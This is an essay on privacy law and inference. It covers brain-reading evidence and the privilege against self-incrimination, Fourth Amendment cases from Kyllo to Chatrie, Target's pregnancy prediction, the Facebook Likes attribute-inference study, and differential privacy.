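Police use a person's thumb mainly to unlock a phone, whereas investigators who measure a person's brain want the signal itself to show what that person knows or thinks. Escobar Veas (2025), in *Brain-Reading Technologies and the Right Against Self-Incrimination*, describes three techniques for inferring something mental from something physical.

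Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) shows which brain regions are more active by tracking blood flow, since active tissue needs oxygen. In lie-detection studies, people answer questions inside the scanner, sometimes answering the same question once truthfully and once falsely. Researchers assume that lying takes more effort, because a liar has to recall the truth, suppress it and make up something else. If the prefrontal region, behind the forehead, is more active during an answer, they judge the answer more likely to be a lie. The inference is shaky, since embarrassment or a hard question can also take effort, and rehearsed lies seem to involve different areas from spontaneous ones. The person also has to keep still and answer the questions.

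Recognition tests use a signal called the P300, a tiny change in voltage that electrodes on the scalp can detect about 300 milliseconds after a person notices something significant to them. Suppose a murderer used a chisel and the police have kept this quiet. An examiner shows the suspect pictures of a chisel, other possible weapons such as a knife, and a red apple. The suspect has to report the apple whenever it appears, to prove that he is paying attention. To an innocent person, the chisel is just one possible weapon among several. If the suspect responds much more strongly to it than to the other weapons, the examiner infers that he recognises it. The test does not detect lies, and it cannot show how the suspect learned about the chisel. If the detail leaked, he may have read it in a newspaper.

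One question proves little, so examiners ask about several details of the crime. Suppose there are six questions with five options each, and an innocent person's strongest response is equally likely to fall on any option. An innocent person then has about a 1.7% chance of responding most strongly to the true detail on at least four questions. A guilty person who does so 80% of the time on each question has about a 90% chance of reaching at least four. The calculation fails if the details have leaked, or if one option stands out to everybody.

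Escobar Veas gives no error rate for lie scans or recognition tests, and laboratory results depend heavily on how the test is designed and whether people try to beat it. Recognition tests are nonetheless routine in Japan, where about 100 trained examiners handle some 5,000 cases a year. These examiners have relied mainly on sweat, breathing and heartbeat rather than brain waves.

Semantic decoding comes closest to what most people mean by mind reading. In 2023, Jerry Tang and colleagues built a decoder that turns fMRI recordings into running text while a person listens to a story or silently imagines telling one. Each volunteer first listened to 16 hours of stories in the scanner, and the researchers used the scans to train a model that predicts how that person's brain responds to particular phrases. Because there are far more words to decode than brain images, the decoder generates candidate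 sentences rather than translating each image. It predicts the brain response to each candidate and keeps the one whose prediction best fits the recording.

The decoder's output is a best guess at the gist. When one volunteer heard a speaker say that she did not have her driver's licence yet, the decoder produced a sentence about a woman who had not even started learning to drive. In 2023, the output closely matched the intended meaning about half the time, but that figure is a poor guide to what a decoder could do now. The output was unintelligible for people who had not done the training and for those who resisted by thinking of something else. The researchers warned that later decoders might overcome both limits.

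### Classifying the signal, the act or the cooperation

Escobar Veas argues that under the traditional rule, which protects only testimony, the state's power to force a suspect to take these tests depends on whether a court classifies the information investigators obtain or the act they demand.

He reads *Doe* as a rule about information. On that reading, lie scans and recognition tests would yield physical evidence, because investigators look at where blood flows or whether a wave appears, not at anything the suspect expresses. A decoder's output would be testimony, because investigators want its content. Under *Muniz*, the suspect's act matters instead, which reverses two of these results. A lie scan would be testimonial because the suspect has to answer questions. A decoder requires no answers, so a transcript of the suspect's silent thoughts would be physical evidence. The P300 test is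 hard to place, since the suspect has to report the red apple but says nothing about the crime.

This reading of *Doe* is open to question. The opinion describes the privilege as sparing the accused from revealing, "directly or indirectly, his knowledge of facts relating him to the offense". A suspect's memory of the murder weapon is such knowledge, and a prosecutor would show a jury the voltage only to prove that memory. But he is right that people have little idea of whether the privilege protects their silent thoughts if those thoughts might count as physical evidence depending on which precedent a judge follows.

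Escobar Veas prefers a rule that stops the state from making a suspect cooperate, whatever kind of evidence results. German courts already apply a version of this rule. They allow the police to hold a suspect down for a blood test, which he only has to endure, but not to make him blow into a breathalyser, which requires him to act. The rule also has some American support. In *Hubbell*, Justices Clarence Thomas and Antonin Scalia suggested that "witness" originally meant anyone who furnishes evidence, and *Opening Pandora's Phone*, an article in the *Texas Law Review*, finds a similarly broad view in *Boyd v. United States* (1886).

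| Technique | By information (*Doe*) | By act (*Muniz*) | By cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| fMRI lie detection | Physical | Testimonial | Protected |
| P300 recognition test | Physical | Unclear | Protected |
| Semantic decoding | Testimonial | Physical | Protected |

A cooperation rule fits the phone cases rather well, since Payne only had to let the officer use his thumb, whereas Schwartz had to act. It would also protect a suspect against all three brain techniques in their present form, because he has to answer questions, attend to pictures or help train a decoder. But this protection depends on the machines' current limits. If a decoder worked on a suspect who resisted or had never helped train it, the police would no longer need his cooperation, and the rule would stop protecting him just when the technique became most invasive.

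In *Incriminating Thoughts* (2012), the legal scholar Nita Farahany proposed four types of evidence instead of two. Identifying evidence consists of physical traits, such as a fingerprint, and automatic evidence consists of involuntary responses. Memorialised evidence is stored knowledge, and uttered evidence is what a person communicates. In a 2025 piece for CAFE, Farahany applied these types to the use of Payne's and Schwartz's thumbs. She classed Payne's as identifying evidence. She classed Schwartz's as memorialised evidence that became uttered, because the order forced him to draw on something he knew and communicate it by complying.

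Farahany complains that neither court adequately defined terms such as "cognitive exertion", and the spectrum is clearer than those terms. It helps explain why face unlocking is hard to classify. An officer who holds a phone in front of a passive suspect's face uses only a physical trait, but if he says "look at your phone", the suspect has to understand the order and choose to comply. The spectrum is less helpful for the P300. Farahany counts it as memorialised because it indicates stored knowledge, but it is also involuntary, which is the mark of automatic evidence. Sorting evidence into four types also doesn't settle which of them the privilege should cover, since a diary is a record of stored knowledge too, and police with a warrant may read it.

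### Whether recognition is physical evidence or testimony

The P300 test is the hardest case for the distinction between body and mind. The signal is physical, like blood, but the examiner uses it to infer something the suspect has declined to say.

One can argue that the brain recording is physical evidence because the suspect makes no statement. He could not lie if he wanted to, so he never faces the "cruel trilemma". The voltage means nothing until an examiner compares it with his responses to the other pictures, so under the D.C. Circuit's second explanation it belongs with blood and handwriting. People also infer mental states from bodies all the time. The officer who stopped Payne reported that he was trembling, sweating and stammering, and the judges counted his nervousness among the reasons the search of his phone was lawful. If every bodily sign of what a person knows were testimony,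 Payne's sweating would be testimony too. Electrodes detect such signs more precisely than an officer's eyes, but greater precision has never turned physical evidence into testimony.

But a strong response to the chisel, unlike alcohol in the blood, depends on what the suspect remembers. The examiner has in effect asked "Do you know this object?" and obtained a yes. The Ninth Circuit might reply that the law can treat two acts differently even when they have the same result, as it does with unlocking a phone by thumb and by passcode. But the officer who opened Payne's phone didn't need anything from Payne's memory, and the examiner in a recognition test wants only to learn what the suspect remembers. The judges in that case treated exerting one's mind and divulging its contents as much the same thing, but a P300 test reveals what the suspect remembers with barely any effort on his part. Being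 unable to lie in the test also does little to protect him, because he can't keep silent either unless he shuts his eyes.

Testimony seems the better classification, at least when the state makes a suspect take the test. The examiner uses pictures to ask a question designed so that only someone with inside knowledge will respond. *Muniz* supports this, because the police there also asked a question to learn something about the man from his response. A scan that happened to reveal a tumour would be different, since the tumour doesn't depend on anything the suspect knows. The classification is awkward, though, because a detective who shows a suspect a photograph of the chisel and watches the suspect's face is also asking a question. A judge who protects the brain response would have to protect the facial reaction too, or explain why using electrodes makes a difference.

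However, the privilege does not protect people who give off such signals voluntarily. Farahany's example in the CAFE article is Meta's Neural Band, a wristband that detects signals from the wearer's muscles before a movement is visible. Or suppose the pregnant worker agrees to wear a headset that measures her concentration, and her clinic's logo appears on her screen among a dozen others. The recording is permitted data, but an analyst might infer from it that she knows the clinic. If the police obtained the recording from her employer, the privilege would not protect it, just as it does not protect her lunch orders. She would have to argue that the police had carried out an unreasonable search under the Fourth Amendment.

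## Heat from a house and location from a phone: when an inference counts as a search

The Fourth Amendment protects people's "persons, houses, papers, and effects" against unreasonable searches and seizures. Unlike the privilege against self-incrimination, it applies whether or not anyone made the suspect speak. A court first decides whether officials conducted a search. If they did, the search must have been reasonable, which in a criminal investigation usually means that they needed a warrant. A judge or magistrate issues a warrant on probable cause, a fair probability that the police will find evidence where they want to look. If officials didn't conduct a search, the amendment doesn't restrict them, so whether it restricts the police when they infer something depends largely on what they did to make the inference.

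### Reasonable expectations and records that others hold

A search once required a trespass. That changed with *Katz v. United States* (1967), in which agents had listened to a man's calls through a device on the outside of a telephone booth. The Supreme Court held that this was a search even though the agents never entered the booth, because the caller was entitled to rely on the booth's privacy. Under the test that grew out of the case, officials conduct a search when they intrude on something a person seeks to keep private and society would recognise that expectation of privacy as reasonable. A driver on a public road cannot reasonably expect to go unseen, since anybody can watch the car go by. Critics have long called the test circular, because what people can reasonably expect depends partly on what courts let the police do.

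People lose most of this protection when they give information to a business. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), the Court held that a bank's customer had no reasonable expectation of privacy in his cheques and deposit slips, and in *Smith v. Maryland* (1979) it held the same about the numbers a person dials. The justices reasoned that anyone who reveals his affairs to a company takes the risk that the company will tell the police. Lawyers call this the third-party doctrine. It leaves police a lot of room for inference, because a cheque made out to a clinic is still a bank record, no matter what a detective can infer from it.

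### The heat outside Danny Kyllo's house

Inference was central to the Supreme Court case *Kyllo v. United States* (2001). William Elliott, a federal agent, suspected that Danny Kyllo was growing marijuana in his home in Florence, Oregon. Growing it indoors usually takes powerful lamps, which give off a lot of heat. Early one morning in January 1992, Elliott and a colleague sat in a car across the street and pointed a thermal imager, which shows how warm surfaces are, at the building. It showed that the garage roof and one side wall were hotter than the rest of Kyllo's home and much warmer than his neighbours' units. Elliott concluded that Kyllo was growing marijuana under halide lamps. A magistrate judge issued a warrant based on the scan, some utility bills and tips from informants, and agents found more than 100 plants.

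The imager measured heat on the outside of the house and could not see through the walls. Elliott inferred what was happening inside. Justice Stevens, dissenting with three colleagues, thought this decided the case, because he saw a constitutional difference between seeing into a private place and reasoning from what anyone outside could detect. He argued that heat leaving a house enters the public domain, as the smell of cooking does, and that a neighbour might notice snow melting faster on one part of the roof. He found it "quite absurd" to call the agents' thought processes a search. He warned that, on the majority's approach, an officer whose infrared camera showed a man carrying a pizza into a house at night would have searched the house by concluding that somebody inside liked pizza.

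Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for the five-justice majority, replied that the device in *Katz* had also picked up only what reached the outside, in that case sound waves. He pointed out that even the output of radar that penetrates walls needs analysis, so if the need for inference meant that no search had occurred, the police could use the very devices that Stevens said he would forbid. Scalia also cited *United States v. Karo* (1984), in which the police had inferred from a beeper's signal that a can of ether was inside a house, and the Court had held that the monitoring was an unlawful search. He therefore dismissed the proposition that "inference insulates a search" as "novel".

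Scalia has the stronger argument here. Hardly any instrument directly measures the fact its user wants to know. Somebody has to interpret the output of a thermometer, a microphone or a satellite, so an exemption for inference would cover nearly all surveillance technology. But Stevens protested that Scalia had misread him and that his point was that an inference cannot itself be a search. Scalia answered in a footnote that if Stevens meant only that, "we certainly agree". He explained that the Court was judging the agents' measurement of the heat, not their reasoning. Both sides therefore accepted that drawing a conclusion is not a search, despite their dispute over the imager.

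Under the ruling, whether the police have conducted a search depends mostly on how they get the information. Scalia wrote that they might learn how many people live in a house by watching it all year, but that this would not make it lawful to break in and count. The utility bills were also evidence that Kyllo was using lamps, and no justice suggested that obtaining the bills was a search. The Court sent the case back so that a trial judge could decide whether the bills and the tips were enough for a warrant without the scan.

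The rule also depends on what is learned, because it covers technology that reveals something about the inside of a home that officials could otherwise have learned only by going in. Scalia refused to rank such facts by how private they were, since in the home "all details are intimate details". The imager might have shown at what hour "the lady of the house" took her sauna, or only that someone had left a closet light on, and no officer could know which beforehand.

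Scalia limited the rule, at least for the time being, to devices "not in general public use". Stevens observed that anyone could already rent a thermal imager by telephone. He also observed that the threat to privacy grows as such devices spread, which makes it strange for the protection to end once they are common.

### Cell-site records and the robberies

In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), Chief Justice John Roberts relied on Scalia's reply when he extended protection to movements outside the home. According to FindLaw's copy of the opinion, police in Detroit had arrested four men over a series of robberies at Radio Shack and T-Mobile shops. One confessed to nine robberies and named accomplices. Prosecutors then got court orders for Timothy Carpenter's cell-site records, which show which antenna a phone connected to and when. The orders required only reasonable grounds to believe the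 records were relevant, a much lower standard than probable cause. Prosecutors received 12,898 location points over 127 days, an average of 101 a day.

Investigators have to interpret these records to learn anything about a crime. Each record placed Carpenter's phone in a wedge-shaped area of one-eighth of a square mile to four square miles, which in a city can include hundreds of blocks. Being in the right area during one robbery proves little, but the phone was near four of the nine robberies. Suppose an innocent man's phone had a 5% chance of being in the right area during each robbery, independently of the others. The chance of at least four matches would be about 0.06%. This calculation would be misleading for a man who lived near several of the shops, which is why Justice Anthony Kennedy noted in dissent that the evidence would be stronger if Carpenter's phone was not usually in those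 areas.

The government argued that the location records were too imprecise to place Carpenter at a crime scene on their own, so obtaining them was not a search. Roberts replied that the Court had already rejected the idea that "inference insulates a search". He explained that the government could combine the records with other information to deduce a detailed log of Carpenter's movements. The prosecutor had done roughly that at trial, telling jurors that Carpenter was "right where the . . . robbery was", which is hard to reconcile with the government's argument to the Supreme Court.

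Roberts also relied on inference to explain why location records are sensitive. He borrowed Justice Sonia Sotomayor's argument about GPS tracking in *United States v. Jones* (2012) that a record of someone's movements reveals their "familial, political, professional, religious, and sexual associations". The records don't list these associations, so somebody has to infer them by connecting an address with a church or a lover. Roberts treated what they could learn as a reason to rule against the government.

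The majority of five also declined to apply the third-party doctrine. They reasoned that people do not share their location with a phone company in any ordinary sense, because a phone creates the records simply by being on and few people can manage without one. Kennedy found it illogical that the police could get records of every credit card purchase a person made over several years without a warrant, but needed one for a week of rough locations. Roberts called the decision narrow and expressed no view on requests for every phone near a given antenna at a given time.

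### Nineteen phones near a credit union

The Supreme Court considered a similar request in *Chatrie v. United States*, decided on 29 June 2026. In May 2019 an armed man robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, of $195,000. Camera footage and witnesses showed that he had come from beside a neighbouring church and seemed to be talking on a phone, but the police could learn nothing more. They got a geofence warrant, which requires a company to hand over location data for every phone inside a given area. The warrant went to Google and covered everything within 150 metres of the credit union.

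Google's data came from Location History, a service that runs constantly once a user switches it on. It recorded a phone's position about every two minutes, or about 720 times a day, compared with 101 for Carpenter's phone. It could place a phone within about 20 metres, whereas the smallest of Carpenter's wedges covered more than 250 times the area of a circle with that radius. Location History could also estimate height, and so distinguish a doctor's office on the first floor from an apartment on the tenth.

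The police worked through the data in three steps. Google first gave them anonymous records for 19 users who had been inside the circle during the hour around the robbery. The police cut the list to nine, and Google supplied two hours of movements for each user, including those outside the circle. They then cut it to three, and Google gave them the names. One was Okello Chatrie, whose phone had entered the circle about ten minutes before the robbery and headed towards a residential area straight afterwards.

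At each step the officers decided whose privacy to invade further by inferring who might be the robber. The warrant said only that they would "attempt to narrow down the list" by comparing the data with what they knew of the crime. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, joined by Sotomayor, wrote that the officers first asked for further data on all 19 users and narrowed the list only because Google insisted. Three of the nine people they chose had travelled to or from places such as homes, a school and a hospital. Jackson and Sotomayor would have held the second and third steps unconstitutional. Their objection suggests that courts could supervise inferences by making the police justify a conclusion to a magistrate before using it to get more data.

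Six justices agreed that obtaining the data was a search, but only five joined the opinion, by Justice Elena Kagan. The five left the appeals court to decide whether the warrant had made the search reasonable. Kagan held that the third-party doctrine did not apply. The government argued that Location History, unlike cell-site records, was optional and that only about a third of account holders had switched it on. She replied that Google had prompted people repeatedly, had told some of them that their devices would not "work correctly" without it, and did not say in the prompt how often or how precisely it would track them. She added that nearly everything people do on a smartphone, including sending an email, requires them to opt in to something.

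By the same reasoning, if switching on a service does not count as sharing one's movements with the police, it is hard to see why it should count as agreeing to everything somebody could deduce from those movements. But Kagan was deciding what the state may demand from Google, not what Google itself may do with the data.

### One stop at a doctor's office

The government's main argument in *Chatrie* was that two hours of location data reveal too little for obtaining them to count as a search. "A single stop at a doctor's office", its lawyers wrote, "does not in itself identify the reason for the visit". This is a more careful version of the argument that failed in *Carpenter*, where police had to infer an exact place from a rough area. Here the place is known, and police would have to infer why the person went there.

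Kagan replied that short trips can be private too, and took examples from Sotomayor's opinion in *Jones*, such as visits to a psychiatrist, an abortion clinic, an AIDS treatment centre and a criminal defence lawyer. With Location History, the police can also start from a place and find out who was there. Her reply only partly answers the government, because in each of her examples the address largely reveals the reason for the visit. A family doctor's address reveals less, since the visit could be about anything from a sore knee to a pregnancy.

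Kagan's more important answer was that the amount learned does not matter. She took an example from *Kyllo*, in which an officer who opens a front door a crack and sees only the rug has still searched the house. In *Katz*, the police recorded only 18 minutes of conversation, and that was still a search. Pressed at the hearing, the government's lawyer accepted that tracking someone into a private home for two hours would "probably" be a search, but added that Chatrie had not gone home. Kagan replied that whether something is a search cannot depend on what officers find, because they don't know that when they begin. On this view, nobody has to work out how good an inference the data would support. That makes the rule easier to apply, but it also means the Supreme Court never settled how much one visit reveals. None of the five opinions discusses inference by name, and Kagan did not repeat the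 line about inference insulating a search.

The three dissenters only partly agreed with one another. Justice Clarence Thomas joined only the part of Justice Samuel Alito's dissent arguing that the Court should not have decided the question. Alito thought Chatrie was almost certain to lose anyway, because courts admit evidence that officers obtained in reasonable reliance on a warrant. Google had also changed its storage in 2025 so that it could no longer answer such warrants. Justice Amy Coney Barrett accepted *Carpenter* but agreed with Alito that it did not help Chatrie, who had been moving about in public and had chosen to let Google record where he went. Alito added that two hours around a credit union was nothing like 127 days of someone's life, and that a court could exclude any data revealing what Chatrie did in a private place.

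Writing only for himself, Alito also argued that nobody owns facts about his own movements. He noted that Google had handed over a spreadsheet summarising its files, not the files themselves. He reasoned that if Chatrie had written a private memoir about his crimes, the police could have asked its proofreader whether Chatrie was at the credit union that day. Alito is surely right that people do not own facts, but under *Katz* a search does not depend on ownership, and measuring the heat that had left Kyllo's walls was a search even though he did not own that heat.

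Alito's complaint about bank records is harder to dismiss. Card payments can show that someone has seen a psychiatrist or given money to a church, and paying by card is about as hard to avoid as carrying a phone. Yet under *Miller*, the police can still obtain bank records without a warrant. If location data deserves protection because of what people can infer from it, purchase records seem to deserve it too. Kagan repeated *Carpenter*'s statement that location data is far more revealing than bank records. That may have been true of a few months of cheques in the 1970s, but it is doubtful now.

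### New analysis of data the police already hold

All three rulings are about acquiring data. Agents measured the heat from Kyllo's house, prosecutors compelled phone companies to hand over Carpenter's records, and police used a warrant to get Chatrie's from Google. The justices did not hold in any of these cases that officials conduct a new search when they draw a new inference from data they already hold lawfully, and the footnote in *Kyllo* suggests that they do not.

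Justice Gorsuch came closest to such a rule in *Chatrie*. He agreed with the result but would drop the expectation-of-privacy test, since nobody knows whether it concerns the privacy people do expect or the privacy they ought to. He concluded instead that Location History was Chatrie's property, because Chatrie could edit it, delete it and keep others out. He used the dictionary sense of "search", which is to look through something to find something. The government therefore searched when it made Google go through the data, and again when it "later examined that data for itself". Taken literally, this would cover a second look at an old file. But no other justice joined him, and he was describing officers working under the original warrant, not analysts returning to the data years later.

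Lower courts have reached different conclusions about whether the Fourth Amendment applies again when the government examines information it already holds. In *Boroian v. Mueller* (2010), the First Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that keeping a man's lawfully obtained DNA profile and comparing it with others in a government database was not a new search. *United States v. Hasbajrami* (2019) involved emails that intelligence agencies had collected without a warrant while monitoring foreigners abroad. The Second Circuit held that looking through the stored emails for a particular person's messages was a separate event under the Fourth Amendment and had to be reasonable in itself. In a decision made public in January 2025, a trial judge ruled that officials had violated the amendment by making such queries about Agron Hasbajrami without a warrant, but did not suppress the evidence.

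So the law sometimes treats the later use of lawfully held data as a search. But a query retrieves messages that already exist, while an inference can produce a fact that none of them contains. *Hasbajrami* protects people against officials finding what is in stored messages, and extending that protection to what officials can deduce from them would be a further step.

In *Carpenter v. United States*, a commentary named after the case, the legal scholar Margot Kaminski (2018) argued that the Court had begun to take that step. She read Roberts as recognising that harmless data can become sensitive through the inferences people draw from it, and as having started to see that the law should protect "sensitive inferences themselves". She is plainly right on the first point, but the second is a hopeful reading, because Roberts used inference only to explain why the police needed a warrant for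 the records. Kaminski also saw that if location data is sensitive because of what it can reveal, the same may be true of phone records, bank records or "everything".

Orin Kerr, whose 2012 article *The Mosaic Theory of the Fourth Amendment* Kaminski cites, opposed an earlier move in this direction. Kerr argued that courts should judge each step of an investigation separately, and should not treat a series of steps as a search when no single step is one. By that reasoning, combining lawfully held facts does not make them the product of a search. This approach usefully leaves detectives free to think. A detective who rereads a file and notices a connection has done good work, and could not have asked a magistrate to approve the idea before having it.

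This argument is less convincing when an agency runs new software over a million people's stored records. Officials decide to do that, and a magistrate could review the decision beforehand, as with a geofence warrant. Scalia and Roberts both insisted that the rules for collecting data must take account of more sophisticated technology to come. Better software can reveal new facts in stored data, just as a better sensor can reveal what is behind a wall, and the police may have acquired the data before anyone could draw the inference.

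Suppose the pregnant worker was one of the nine people near the credit union, the warrant was valid, and her two hours of movements ended at a clinic. The police would have learned this while looking for a robber. If an analyst combined her location data with other lawfully held records a year later and inferred that she had been pregnant, nothing in *Kyllo*, *Carpenter* or *Chatrie* would require a second warrant.

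## Shopping records and Facebook Likes: predicting traits people did not state

In attribute inference, a statistical model predicts a personal trait from data that does not state it. The most famous example is the story of a shop predicting pregnancy from what customers buy, which people often retell with more confidence than the evidence supports.

### Target's pregnancy score

*How Companies Learn Your Secrets* (Duhigg, 2012) describes how two marketing colleagues asked Andrew Pole, a statistician the retailer Target hired in 2002, whether he could work out that a customer was pregnant, "even if she didn't want us to know". New parents are valuable to retailers because their buying habits are changing. Birth records are usually public, so retailers send parents offers once a baby arrives. Target wanted to reach women in their second trimester, before its competitors knew they were pregnant.

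Target already gave each shopper a Guest ID number wherever it could, and linked it to what she bought and which Target emails she opened. Pole began with the women on Target's baby-shower registry, who had volunteered their due dates, and looked at how their purchases changed as the date approached. For example, they bought more unscented lotion around the start of the second trimester, and stocked up on calcium, magnesium and zinc in the first 20 weeks. By combining purchases of about 25 products, he could give any shopper a pregnancy score and estimate her due date. He then scored every regular female shopper in the national database and produced a list of tens of thousands of women who were probably pregnant.

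This part of the story is well supported. Duhigg interviewed Pole, and Pole had described the project himself at an industry conference in 2010, as Piatetsky (2014) points out in *Did Target Really Predict a Teen's Pregnancy?*. But Duhigg does not report how many of the women on the list were actually pregnant. The article's figure of an 87% chance of pregnancy is for a shopper whom a Target employee made up as an illustration.

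The evidence for the anecdote that made the story famous is much weaker. About a year after Pole built the model, a man walked into a Target outside Minneapolis and complained that the company had sent his daughter, a high school student, coupons for baby clothes and cribs. The manager apologised, and phoned a few days later to apologise again. By then the father had talked to his daughter and learned that she was due in August. Duhigg attributes the account to one unnamed employee who took part in the conversation. Target replied to a summary of Duhigg's reporting that almost all of it was inaccurate but refused to say which parts, so its denial does little to settle whether the anecdote is true.

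Even if the conversation took place, it doesn't show that Pole's model had identified the daughter. Eric Siegel, who founded the conference where Pole spoke, told Piatetsky that it very likely had not. Duhigg tells the anecdote alongside his account of the model but never states that the daughter's score triggered the mailing, and she may have been put in the wrong marketing group. Siegel also noted that Target disguised its baby offers, for instance by printing a lawn mower next to the nappies, so a father should not have noticed them. But Duhigg does not say whether Target began the disguise before or after the Minneapolis mailing, which weakens this argument. Legal writers have still repeated the anecdote as fact. Holder (2020), in *What We Don’t Know They Know*, dates it to 2003 and states that Target identified the girl from her shopping history.

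The marketers' request matters more than the story of the father for deciding when inference resembles extraction. They asked for a way to learn a fact that a woman wanted to keep to herself. There was nothing wrong with their method, since the purchases were Target's own records, and a coupon for nappies is a mild use. But Target also hid the inference. An executive told Duhigg that customers would use the coupons "as long as a pregnant woman thinks she hasn't been spied on". A customer can hardly object to the use of an inference that the company has taken care to hide from her. Kaiser Fung, whom Piatetsky quotes, has a simpler explanation for the lawn mowers. He says Target knew many of the booklets would go to women who weren't pregnant.

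### Predicting traits from Likes

*Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior* (Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel, 2013), published a year later, did more than any other academic study to establish attribute inference. It used data from 58,466 American volunteers who had used a Facebook application called myPersonality. The volunteers supplied their profiles and their Likes, the clicks that endorse a page, band or brand. Many also took psychological tests or answered surveys. Likes were public by default at the time.

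The researchers built a table with a row for each person and a column for each of 55,814 Likes, and put a 1 wherever a person had clicked. The average person had 170 Likes, so nearly all of the table was zeros. They used singular-value decomposition to compress the columns into 100 components, each capturing a pattern of Likes that tend to go together. They then fitted a regression that weighted the components to predict each trait. To check the predictions, they split the sample into ten parts and tested a model on each part after fitting it to the other nine. For sexual orientation and drug use, they had fewer labelled people and kept only 30 components.

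| Groups the model had to tell apart | Reported accuracy |
|---|---|
| African American and white users | 95% |
| Men and women | 93% |
| Gay and straight men | 88% |
| Democrats and Republicans | 85% |
| Christians and Muslims | 82% |
| Gay and straight women | 75% |
| Users and non-users of drugs, alcohol or cigarettes | 65–73% |
| People whose parents did or did not separate before they were 21 | 60% |

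Few of the Likes that helped predict a trait stated it directly. Fewer than 5% of the users labelled as gay had clicked on explicitly gay pages, so the model relied on popular Likes that were only weakly informative, such as Britney Spears. A Like for curly fries was among the best predictors of high intelligence, for no obvious reason. But Likes don't predict every trait well, and the figure for parents' separation is not far above chance.

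The researchers counted a man as gay if his profile said he was interested only in men, and judged race from profile pictures. A man who concealed his orientation by listing an interest in women would have counted as straight, and a model that correctly predicted he was gay would have been scored as wrong. So the study measured how well Likes predict the orientation people openly state. It is reasonable to expect the patterns to carry over to people who are hiding theirs, but the researchers did not test this.

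The accuracy figures are also easy to misread, because they are areas under the receiver-operating characteristic curve (AUC), which measures ranking. Solove, for example, writes that the researchers correctly identified people's race 95% of the time, but that number is the AUC. For sexual orientation, the model gives the gay man the higher score in 88% of randomly chosen pairs of one gay and one straight man, compared with 50% for guessing. This is an easier task than labelling strangers, because each pair is known to contain one of each. Only 4.3% of the men with a recorded orientation were recorded as gay, so a program that called every man straight would label 95.7% of them correctly without identifying any gay men.

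### From one clue to several

When a model flags a shopper as having a trait, the chance that it is right depends heavily on how rare the trait is. Suppose 5% of shoppers have the trait, and the model flags 80% of those who have it and 10% of those who don't. Among 1,000 shoppers, it would flag 40 of the 50 who have the trait and 95 of the 950 who don't. Of those 135 flags, 40 would be right, so a flagged shopper would have about a 30% chance of having the trait.

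This test is good by the standards of the Facebook study. If the scores in both groups followed bell curves of equal width, its AUC would be about 93%, the same as the Facebook model's for telling men from women. On the same assumption, a model with an AUC of 88% that wrongly flagged 10% of straight men would catch about 65% of gay men. Only 4.3% of the men in the sample were gay, so about 23% of the men it flagged would be gay.

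In the shopping example, a second clue of the same strength would pick out 32 of the 40 flagged shoppers who have the trait and, on average, 9.5 of the 95 who don't. The chance that a shopper with both clues has the trait is 32 in 41.5, or about 77%. A third such clue would raise it to about 96%. The odds start at 1 to 19, and each clue multiplies them by eight, because people with the trait are eight times as likely as others to show that clue.

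The multiplication works only if the clues are independent both among people who have the trait and among people who don't, meaning that within each group, showing one clue makes the other no more likely. Real clues overlap, however. A man with sensitive skin may buy both unscented lotion and scent-free soap, so the soap adds less evidence than it appears to. If the second clue only repeated the first, the chance would stay at 30%. Requiring both clues also misses more people, since 18 of the 50 shoppers with the trait lack at least one.

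Still, a few clues together can come close to disclosing a sensitive fact that a single clue would usually only suggest. Similarly, in the Facebook study, one random Like per person helped the model a little, and accuracy kept rising with more Likes, though each added less than the last.

### Patterns learned from other people

People who dislike such predictions may decide to withhold the sensitive fact. That may achieve very little, because the company learns what the clues mean from other people. Target needed only a small number of women on its registry to give their due dates. It could then search everyone else's records for the purchases those women had made.

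Solon Barocas and Helen Nissenbaum, in *Big Data's End Run Around Procedural Privacy Protections* (2014), call this the "tyranny of the minority". When a few people disclose a trait, they expose others who share their more visible habits, whether or not those others agreed. The more representative the disclosing group is, the less any one person's refusal matters. Asking for consent more clearly would not help, since the women on the registry may already have given valid consent.

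Withholding information can still work, though, if a person withholds the clues as well as the secret. To flag a shopper, Target needed both the pattern and a record of her purchases. She had no control over the pattern, but if she had paid cash and used no coupons, Target would have had little to apply it to. But the clues are things like soap, and most people don't know which ones to hide. Kosinski and colleagues warn that avoiding explicitly gay pages may not be enough to hide that a user is gay.

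### What differential privacy protects

Computer scientists use differential privacy to distinguish precisely between what a data set reveals about its members and what it shows about people in general. In *The Promise of Differential Privacy*, Dwork (2011) gives the example of a study that finds that smoking causes cancer. Mary, a smoker who took part, then has to pay more for insurance. The finding would have harmed her just as much if she had never been in the study, and it may also help her if it persuades her to quit. Differential privacy aims to ensure that the study can harm her only through its conclusions.

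Formally, let D and D′ be two data sets that are identical except that one contains one extra person's record. Let K be a randomised procedure for answering questions about the data, such as one that adds random noise to each count. K gives ε-differential privacy if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[K(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[K(D′) ∈ S].

The procedure would be almost as likely to produce the same output without any given person's data. With ε at 0.1, including someone's record can make an outcome at most about 10.5% more likely. This guarantee holds whatever else the reader of the output knows. A smaller ε gives more privacy but less accurate answers, and the loss of privacy adds up as people ask more questions.

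Randomised response, an old survey technique, shows how this can work. Suppose a researcher asks each of 1,000 women whether she is pregnant, but has her toss a coin in private first. If it lands heads, she answers truthfully. If it lands tails, she tosses again and says yes for heads or no for tails. A pregnant woman says yes with a probability of 75%, and a woman who isn't pregnant with a probability of 25%. These probabilities differ by a factor of three, which corresponds to an ε of about 1.1. If 50 of the women are pregnant, about 275 will say yes, and the researcher can work back from that to the true rate of 5%. But a woman who said yes has only about a 14% chance of being pregnant.

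Differential privacy does stop some inferences. Dwork and Roth (2014), in *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy*, give the example of a medical database that answers only questions about large groups. An analyst asks how many people in it have the sickle cell trait, then how many people not named X have it, and subtracts. Neither answer identifies Mr X, but the difference reveals whether he has the trait. This inference depends on Mr X's own record, so enough random noise would prevent it. Mary's insurer does not need Mary's record, so differential privacy does not prevent its inference. Dwork and Roth accept that outsiders know more about the smoker after the study than before, but hold that nobody has leaked his information.

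A stricter definition of privacy would compare what others know about a person before and after a study. *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022) objects that this would make all general knowledge, including the link between smoking and cancer, a privacy violation. That seems a decisive reason not to use the comparison as a test for publishing statistics, but it is less clear that it settles what people may do with them.

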